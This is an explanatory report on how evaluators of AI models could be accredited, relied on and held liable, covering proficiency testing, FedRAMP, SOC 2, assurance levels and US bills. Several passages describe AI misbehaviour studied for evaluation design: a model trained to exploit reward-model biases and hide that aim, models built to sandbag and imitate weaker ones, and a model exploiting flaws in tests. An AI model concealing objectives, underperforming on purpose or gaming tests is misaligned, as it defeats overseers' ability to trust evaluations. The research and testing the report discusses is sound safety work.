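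Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, focuses more on oversight after someone qualifies. It wants regular reassessment, public registers of members, peer review, protected channels for complaints, and published disciplinary decisions. It would also require evaluators to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies. A register would let the hospital look up the person who signed a report, which it cannot do with a company's mark alone. But the register would be of little use if the association never expelled anyone.

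### Planting flaws to test evaluators

Laboratories also have to show that they get the right answers. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them what is in it. The organiser then scores each laboratory with

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers reasonable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score beyond 3 in either direction is a failure. If the paint contains 90 milligrams of lead per kilogram and σ is 5, a laboratory that reports 106 scores 3.2 and fails.

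There is no accepted value for how deceptive a model is, so an accreditor has no correct answer to check an evaluator's result against. It can instead plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, built such a test in 2025 for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, and three of the four teams found the planted flaw.

The researchers invented 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. The researchers trained a language model on made-up documents about these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited some of the others, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Further training taught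 it not to reveal this aim.

The four teams knew only that something might be wrong. The three that succeeded had the model's weights and training data. They questioned the model, searched the data and used tools that identify concepts in its internal activity. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, concludes that success depended heavily on access to the training data.

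An accreditor should be cautious about what a pass means. The training data contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited, and a search could find them. A model that became deceptive by accident would have no such documents in its training data, and its flaw might be of a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can use a similar method, because an organiser can measure what a model can do and then train it to hide that ability. The UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators reported such an exercise in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which were built to underperform under certain conditions. The other team could not reliably tell these from the normal ones, partly because some convincingly imitated a weaker model. A little extra training brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the normal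 models, which caused false alarms.

A proficiency test for AI evaluators would therefore have to include clean models, because otherwise an evaluator that reported a flaw in every model would get full marks. The test would also need a fair number of flawed models. An evaluator that finds only 55 per cent of such flaws on average has about a 5 per cent chance of finding five out of five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With 20 flawed models, an evaluator would have to find about 86 per cent on average to have the same chance of a perfect score. The larger test gives much better evidence, but someone has to train 20 models and the evaluator has to spend weeks examining them.

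Researchers have begun to produce many deliberately flawed models, including a published set of 56 with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Evaluators could practise on these, but an accreditor would need new ones for the examination, preferably from someone whose own models the evaluators don't examine.

An evaluator that passes has shown that it can find certain kinds of planted flaws when given a certain level of access. Its accreditation should state which flaws and what access. If an evaluator passed with access to a model's weights and training data, its accreditation shouldn't cover work done through an ordinary customer's interface. This limit would also give the evaluator some leverage, since it could tell a developer offering less access that the job fell outside its accreditation.

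Chemists face a similar limit. When they detect no lead, they report that it is "below the detection limit", because a trace may still be present. AI evaluators could likewise report how often their method finds each kind of planted flaw. They could tell a hospital, for example, that they found no hidden objective using a method that catches 80 per cent of planted ones. That figure would be only a rough guide to how well the method finds flaws that arise on their own.

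### The PIP breast implants

An evaluator can also follow every required procedure and still miss a dangerous product. From about 2001, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that regulators had not approved for medical use. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than those of other brands.

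The implants carried the EU's safety mark throughout. The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, one of the companies descended from the boiler inspection associations. It certified PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP's founder later went to prison.

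TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that it had met its legal duties. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act if they saw signs that a device might break the rules. French courts later held TÜV Rheinland liable to many of the victims for negligence. Even so, an accreditor that checked TÜV Rheinland only against the written procedure might have found little to object to, because the procedure allowed an auditor to approve a manufacturer without opening an implant.

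The people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also find ISO/IEC 42001 too vague. One complained that a company could comply by doing very little or an enormous amount, adding that "if I could build a Walmart between the two, then it's not really useful". An accreditor could make sure that auditors applied the standard consistently, but that wouldn't make a model safer while the standard remained so vague.

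The EU's later medical device rules require surprise audits and allow auditors to take samples of the product. Similarly, AI evaluators could open an ordinary customer account under another name, ask the public model and the version the developer supplied for testing the same questions, and look for differences beyond normal variation. An accreditor could also repeat a sample of finished evaluations, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Both checks cost more than reading a manual, and a fund or levy would need to cover them.

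### Small evaluators and new methods

Stricter accreditation checks favour large testing firms, which can spread the cost over more work. NTIA warned that demanding credentials could "artificially constrain the supply of evaluators", and suggested that openness about methods might be the most important check on quality. Small nonprofits have done much of the best-known testing of frontier models, so a scheme that shut them out could easily lower the standard of testing. A pooled fund could pay their accreditation fees, which would be small compared with the cost of the evaluations.

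A new evaluator needs customers before assessors can watch it work, but customers may insist on accreditation first. Provisional accreditation could solve this problem. An accreditor might let the evaluator run one kind of test for a year, with every report open to re-checking, and grant full accreditation only if the results proved reliable. The narrow scope would also limit the damage if the evaluator did poor work.

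Accreditation can also hold back new methods. If a scope lists the exact tests an evaluator may use, a better test has to wait for approval while developers release new models every few months. Groves and colleagues warn that certificates for individuals could go out of date just as fast. Some accreditors already offer laboratories a "flexible scope", which lets them adapt their methods within set limits and record the reasons. Tests with planted flaws suit this approach because the accreditor can judge what the evaluator found and let the evaluator choose the method.

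Buyers may not notice these limits. Groves and colleagues cite a British poll in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. People who believe that are unlikely to ask whether an accreditation is provisional, or whether it covers biology or chatbots. The accreditor could print the scope and an expiry date next to the mark on every report.

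Expiry dates only work if the accreditor enforces them, which is harder when few other evaluators are available. The EU will face this problem with its stopgap for medical devices if too few bodies have AI designation by 2028. The authorities would then have to either delay products that hospitals want or keep relying on assessors whose knowledge of AI nobody has tested.

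## What downstream users can rely on without testing again

A downstream user relies on someone else's finding by treating it as settled and testing only what it leaves open. A hospital that reads an accredited evaluator's report and then repeats every test saves itself no testing.

The hospital can safely rely on a finding only if its tool runs the version of the model that the evaluator tested. The tools and settings around the model also have to be comparable to those in the test, since a model that only writes text may behave differently once it can search patient records. The evaluator has to state what the finding covers, so that the hospital can see which questions remain, and give an expiry date or a list of changes that would end the finding sooner. The evaluator also has to publish enough detail for an outsider to judge the work. Buyers of cloud services and security products have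 worked with similar conditions for years.

### One cloud assessment for many agencies

The US government started the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011, partly to stop agencies from each assessing the same cloud services. A cloud provider hires an outside assessor to check its security against a government baseline. An agency or FedRAMP reviews the results, and FedRAMP lists the service in a public marketplace. Other agencies can then use the same evidence when deciding whether to approve the service for their own systems.

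By law, agencies must presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for uses up to the security level it covers, according to a White House budget office memorandum that FedRAMP reproduces. An agency can set this presumption aside if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the evidence "wholly or substantially deficient", and it must record its reasons if it repeats the assessment. The presumption lasts only while the provider keeps up the required monitoring. Under new rules, providers must also report every quarter on incidents, major changes and the vulnerabilities they have decided to accept, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

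US federal agencies reuse security assessments of cloud services. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, counted 300 authorised services in April 2023 and 1,478 approvals by 24 large agencies, about five per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each service it was the first to approve. Five agencies each paying that much would spend $1.9 million, so reuse could save a lot. But an agency that reuses an assessment still has to review it and issue its own approval, and GAO found that nobody had collected cost data consistent enough to tell whether the authorisation programme was saving money.

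Agencies also repeat the work. In 2023 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that FedRAMP had "failed to reduce the duplication of efforts" by cloud providers (quoted in FedRAMP, 2025). The rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) now forbid agencies to demand extra material unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP, which suggests that agencies had been asking for more than the standard evidence. Similarly, the US armed forces have reused one another's software approvals less than they intended, according to CSET's *Outpaced*.

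Other agencies leave too much to others. A second trade group, which FedRAMP also quotes, said in 2024 that several agencies never sponsor a service and rely on others even for monitoring. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* warns them: "Do not expect FedRAMP or other agencies to monitor these systems for you!" In June 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reported that GAO had told three agencies, including Veterans Affairs, to fully implement their monitoring of cloud services.

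The shared assessment may be weak. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for government customers, despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. Microsoft had failed for years to supply the encryption documents reviewers wanted. These doubts were not public before ProPublica's report, so an outsider who trusted the authorisation had no reason to look further.

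Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, became the first company to complete FedRAMP's full new process at "Class C", roughly the old moderate level, according to a November report, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). The certification covers how well the service protects government information. An agency that wants to know whether Perplexity's answers are correct still has to test them.

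### The customer's share of the work

Private companies often rely on SOC 2 reports, which follow criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider wishes, over availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The provider pays the auditor and usually shows the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

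A SOC 2 report can list "complementary user entity controls", which are things the auditor assumed the customer would do, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. The auditor's conclusion may not hold for a hospital that neglects them. A report can also leave out the provider's own suppliers. If the note-taking vendor's report doesn't cover the developer that runs the model, the hospital would need a second report.

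AI evaluators could use this list with little change. For example, an evaluator might write that its finding assumes a doctor reads every note before it enters the patient's record. The hospital would then know that it was responsible for ensuring this.

SOC 2 gives providers considerable freedom to design their own controls, so two providers with clean reports may have quite different levels of security. This is partly why many large customers still send providers their own long questionnaires.

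### Certificates that cross borders

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), and a national body certifies the result. Around 30 countries have agreed to accept one another's certificates.

The countries originally accepted certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2 because they wanted evaluations that different laboratories could reproduce and compare. They still accept certificates up to EAL4 if the laboratory follows a detailed set of requirements the countries wrote together for that type of product. Otherwise, other members treat an EAL4 certificate as EAL2, and a maker that wants more recognition may have to pay for further evaluation abroad.

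Even a certificate that everyone accepts depends on its assumptions. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under requirements that assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. That assumption was reasonable for an office network with trusted staff, but the certificate gave much less assurance to a company running Windows 2000 on a server that anyone on the internet could attack.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

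AI has no agreed equivalent of these levels yet. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought; some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
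| AAL-2 | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs, some training data, computing records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; problems in systems it did not sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody knows about yet |

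AVERI and its co-authors call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1, and its work inside Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2.

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements, so a hospital that relies on the auditor also relies on the developer. At AAL-2 the auditor checks that customers are using the model that was audited by comparing statistical signatures. At AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

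The paper also deals with expiry, because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools after an audit, which the paper calls "configuration drift". An audit should therefore name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and its conclusions should lapse when any of these changes materially. But auditors have not agreed on how large a material change is. Users could hardly rely on a certificate for a week if every small edit ended it, but a certificate that ended only with a new model could stay valid through several changes to the safeguards.

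### The tools around the model

A "harness" is the software that connects a model to its tools, memory and instructions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of puzzles with the test organisation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A buyer who saw only one of these scores could badly misjudge what the model would do in a product.

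OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing. They should use the strongest realistic harness to find out what a model can do at its best, hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed to compare models, and attack as hard as a real adversary would to test safeguards. In one set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI would treat a score that is still rising with budget as a lower bound.

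OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they looked for misleading successes. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours once reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. OpenAI has a commercial interest here, since it asks evaluators to include a baseline with its own Codex software. Still, the hospital needs much the same disclosures that OpenAI recommends: the model and its settings, the tools, the safeguards, the budget and the checks.

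Some findings are more likely than others to hold when a model runs in a different harness. If well-funded testers could not get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards off and the best tools available, a note-taking product that uses the same model with fewer tools is unlikely to provide it. A finding that the developer's filters stopped every attack carries over only if the vendor keeps the filters on. Bad results also need careful interpretation, because some hacking tests lower the safeguards on purpose and so don't show how the public version normally behaves (OpenAI, 2026).

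### What EU law makes developers pass on

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to companies that build on those models. Those companies should learn enough from it about the model's abilities and limits to meet their own legal duties. It must include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of most free and open-source models are exempt.

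The minimum list does not include the results of safety evaluations. Developers must record those results but only have to give them to regulators who ask. A developer might share them anyway to explain the model's limits, but the list does not entitle the vendor to them. The hospital is in an even weaker position, because the developer owes the listed documentation to the vendor, not to the vendor's customers.

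Under Article 25, a company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the hospital starts using its note-taking tool to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so once those rules apply, the hospital would take on the duties of a provider. The original vendor would have to give the hospital information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the tool must not be turned into a high-risk system.

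Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a vendor that retrains a model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary retraining uses far less, so a vendor could change a model enough to invalidate an evaluator's findings without taking on those duties.

### A note-taking tool on a certified model

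Suppose an accredited body examines version 4.2 of a model at AAL-2 and issues a certificate that lasts six months. The vendor builds its note-taking tool on version 4.2 without retraining the model. The vendor leaves the developer's filters on, writes its own instructions and connects the tool to the hospital's drug list.

| Question | Does the certificate settle it? | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
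| Could the model give serious help with a biological weapon? | Yes | The evaluator tests again |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Only as far as the evaluator's method can detect one | The evaluator tests again |
| Do the developer's filters block harmful requests? | Yes, while the vendor leaves them on | The evaluator tests again, even if only the filters changed |
| Can text in a patient's record trick the tool into obeying it? | Partly; the vendor must test its own connections | The evaluator and the vendor test again |
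| Does the tool omit drug doses? | No; the vendor tests this | The vendor tests again |
| Does it cope with the hospital's accents, microphones and specialties? | No; the hospital tests this | The hospital tests again |
| Do doctors catch mistakes before signing? | No; the hospital tests this | The hospital tests again if the mistakes change |
| Does the vendor store recordings securely? | No; a SOC 2 report may cover it | No new test unless the data go somewhere new |

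With the certificate, the hospital can skip tests it could never have run itself, but it still has to check almost everything that determines whether the notes are good. Say it compares 300 notes with recordings and finds no serious omissions. If 1 per cent of the tool's notes had serious omissions, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But at 50,000 notes a year, even a rate just below that would mean nearly 500 notes with serious omissions.

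The hospital would have to check about 3,000 notes to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence. Ten hospitals could check 300 each and combine the results, provided they use the same version and settings and see similar patients. The vendor could organise this, which would extend the savings from a shared test to part of the local work.

After an update to version 4.3, the vendor and the hospital can no longer rely on most of this without testing again. If the developer calls the update minor, neither can check that by reading the weights. The hospital can save some effort by keeping its 300 recordings and corrected notes, running the recordings through the new version, and having a doctor review only the places where the new notes differ from the corrected ones. It should keep the recordings away from the vendor, which might otherwise tune the tool to them.

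If each local test costs the $10,000 assumed earlier, testing four updates a year would cost the hospital $40,000. The hospital could ask the vendor to keep it on one version for a year and give 60 days' notice of a change. Several developers already let API customers choose a dated version, though they eventually withdraw old versions and may alter the filters in the meantime. Staying on an old version also delays improvements, including safety fixes, so the contract should let the vendor make urgent fixes and test them afterwards.

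### Who pays when the finding is wrong

Suppose the certificate was wrong because the evaluator carelessly missed a flaw, and the hospital has to withdraw the tool and recheck thousands of notes. It can claim against the vendor under their contract, but a small vendor may not have the money. The hospital has no contract with the evaluator, so it would have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed it a duty of care. Courts have faced this question many times with financial auditors.

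In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and its books included invented sales. Touche supplied 32 numbered, certified copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The finance company Ultramares relied on one of these copies when it lent Stern money, which it lost when Stern collapsed.

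In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for carelessness alone. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one slip could otherwise expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a claim for fraud, which could include certifying accounts without genuinely believing they were accurate.

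The British case *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) had a similar outcome. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. Caparo alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, even though it already owned some shares, because the law requires audits so that shareholders as a group can supervise the company, not to guide individual investments. A duty was more likely where an adviser knew that a particular person or group would receive its statement for a particular kind of transaction and would probably rely on it. Many American states have since adopted a somewhat similar test that protects a limited group of known recipients.

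These cases suggest that a hospital that relied on a report it read on METR's website would struggle to recover its losses from METR. It would have a better claim if an evaluator had addressed the report to hospitals choosing note-taking tools. Publishing findings openly makes them useful to more people, but it also weakens each reader's claim if the findings are wrong.

Patients may be better protected than hospitals, because courts are more willing to find a duty of care where carelessness causes injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable to many women with PIP implants. A patient harmed by a missing dose would still have to show that the evaluator's mistake contributed to the harm, which would be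 difficult if the evaluator had tested only the model.

If evaluators were fully liable to everyone, they could owe far more than they earn. As in the earlier insurance example, one flaw could cost 400 users $1 million each, and no AI evaluator could pay $400 million out of a $2 million fee.

Capping the evaluator's total liability would be more realistic. With a $10 million cap, each user would recover only $25,000 of its $1 million loss, but the evaluator could still lose five times its fee if it were careless. An insurer could cover the claims, which would give it a reason to examine the evaluator's methods. Users would bear the rest of the loss unless they could recover it from the vendor or the developer, which would be harder if a law protected certified developers in court.

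## Who accredits, who chooses and who pays in current laws and proposals

A contract between an evaluator and a developer does little for the hospital, which is not a party to it. A law can require a developer to accept an outside check, and can specify who may carry it out and what the result counts for in court. California enacted a voluntary scheme for outside checks in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would make them compulsory for the largest developers. Both rely on government-approved independent verification organisations (IVOs), but the company being checked still chooses the IVO and normally pays it.

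### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its outside checks depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four further sponsors, two from each party.

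| Class of developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and a licensed IVO |

The spending test counts money however a company books it, so a developer could not avoid it by renting computers, as it could avoid a levy on capital spending. But both checks apply only to developers that meet both tests, so one with almost nothing to sell would avoid them however much it spent on training. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which will be a problem if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

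The annual auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test once a year whether its models give help with biological weapons. It can get a clean audit by running that test, but the IVO could still object that once a year is not often enough.

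The annual auditor needs no licence. The developer chooses a firm with demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people who understand frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules still let the developer hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

The IVO's question is harder, because under the bill precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and that the worst incident it could cause would do $1 trillion of damage. An IVO that puts the chance of that incident at 1 per cent a year expects $10 billion of annual damage and approves the precautions, while one that puts it at 10 per cent expects $100 billion and rejects them. No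 test can settle which estimate is right, so a developer that chooses its own IVO has good reason to ask how a candidate estimates such risks before hiring it.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The IVO would therefore not check whether the hospital's note-taking tool omits drug doses.

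### Winning and losing a licence

The Department of Commerce would license IVOs through a new under secretary for AI security. An applicant would submit a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date and prescribe corrections, and which staff and subcontractors it would use. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

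Regulations would have to define that independence, and the definition would affect which organizations qualify. Developers would pay an IVO's fees, so independence can hardly mean having no income from the industry. A rule against doing other business with developers would probably exclude Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's products. A rule that also covered donors with shares in AI companies, or staff who used to work at them, could exclude several of the nonprofits that now do the best-known testing.

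Small specialists could work as subcontractors. SecureBio, for example, could test for biological risks under a larger IVO's licence without examining the rest of the company. It would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, and the larger IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's plan proved misleading, if the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously weakened its work, or if a change compromised its independence. Obsolete methods and failure to carry out its duties under the bill would also be grounds for revocation. An IVO could lose its licence if the models it verified did not reach an acceptable level of safety, unless it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

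Fathom, which sponsored California's scheme, praises the power to revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". That power partly addresses the worry that competing verifiers would become lenient. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for years before anything exposed it. An IVO could also protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to pick out.

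### Who would see the reports

An IVO would report at least every six months. It would have to send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep an unfavorable one from the under secretary. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do about any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the plan. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

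Redactions may protect trade secrets, security, privacy and similar interests. The federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of a redaction that seemed too broad. The hospital could not ask for a review. It also could not use freedom of information law to get the redacted text, because the bill exempts these reports.

If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to tell the government and the developer. Buyers who rely on the finding would also benefit a lot from hearing this, but the IVO only has to publish its regular reports. A buyer such as a hospital could therefore go on relying on a favourable report for months after the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion.

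Anthropic has proposed a more open arrangement, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The evaluator would publish its own review, comment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, and generally be free to criticise the developer.

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the wording may allow a different IVO to do it. These assessments would be discretionary, unlike the random re-checks in Gujarat.

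An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then restrict the model's release or its use inside the company, for up to 45 days at first. Dario Amodei went further in an essay that the committee analysis also quotes. He wants testing by a qualified third party to be mandatory, and he wants the authorities to block or reverse the release of any model that fails.

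### Money, capacity and lawsuits under the bill

The ban on pay that depends on the result applies to the annual auditor. The bill has no such ban for IVOs, even though their judgement matters more. It leaves the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations, but does require IVOs to report where their money comes from.

Large developers would pay the government a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The department would have to pay for licensing IVOs, ordering re-checks and reviewing redactions from its ordinary budget. The bill contains no levy for evaluations, no pooled fund and no rule for assigning IVOs to developers.

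The proposed deadline for hiring an IVO makes some allowance for how few verification bodies exist. A very large developer would have a year, starting on the day the under secretary first licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on work. The duty would never start if no IVO qualified, but one small IVO would be enough to start the year for every very large developer, and they would all compete for its time. That IVO could insist on good terms, which might protect its independence better than any rule on conflicts of interest. As more IVOs won licences, developers would find it easier to shop around.

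GAO, Congress's auditor, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how independent they are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out. GAO could recommend changes, but the bill offers new IVOs no start-up money.

Licensed IVOs would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a catastrophic cyberattack destroyed the records of hundreds of hospitals but injured nobody, the hospitals could not recover their losses from the IVO, even if it had knowingly lied in its report.

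Some immunity is reasonable, because few small nonprofits would take the work without it. But near-total immunity removes insurers' reason to examine an IVO's methods, which a cap on liability would have preserved.

### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, written by Sen. Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026. The law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office. His office presents it as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI.

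The bill shrank considerably in the legislature. An early version would have given certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July would instead have created a seven-member commission, with seats for two AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The commission would have set a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to go well beyond it. That version would not have taken effect without AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors.

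The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not include a commission, protection from lawsuits or a condition about AB 1405. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no fee and came with no appropriation, so the agency will presumably have to do this work within its existing budget.

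An IVO must be free of control by the company it assesses, but it may take payment from that company "at reasonable market rates" if the payment does not depend on the result. The market-rate condition may be hard to apply while so few bodies do this work and donors cover the costs of some. A market rate also does not guarantee good work, as Gujarat's underpaid audits showed.

No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A court might well have considered such an audit anyway, so developers gain little from this clause. Most of the demand for IVOs would have to come from buyers or insurers who ask for an IVO's report.

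SB 813 suits the hospital better than the federal bill in one respect, because it covers AI systems in operation as well as models. The vendor could therefore hire an IVO to test the finished note-taking tool for missing drug doses. But SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the findings. IVOs must send the state a yearly report on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the report need not include what they found in any product. To get the full findings, the hospital would have to require them in its contract with the vendor.

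### State rules and a federal rule

Connecticut's SB 5 includes an IVO pilot. Governor Ned Lamont signed the law despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois passed its frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released the first draft of their federal rules in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

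The July text of the federal bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office expected the bill to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). SB 813 would probably survive because it requires nothing of developers. States could still set rules for the AI they buy, so a state-run hospital could require an IVO's report from every bidder.

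Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version of her bill that would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so she would then have to reintroduce hers.

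At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, called for a standard that companies could follow in all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of overriding them, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Both arguments have merit for verification bodies. A ten-person evaluator could hardly afford to apply for designation in a dozen states. But if the only licence were federal and the department granted it too easily, no state could require developers to accept a stricter check. States could avoid most of the duplication by recognising one another's designations. SB 813 already directs the agency, where practicable, to let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements.

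### Europe's code and the White House accord

The EU does not license evaluators of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which most leading developers have signed, commits developers of the riskiest models to using independent outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers pick the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

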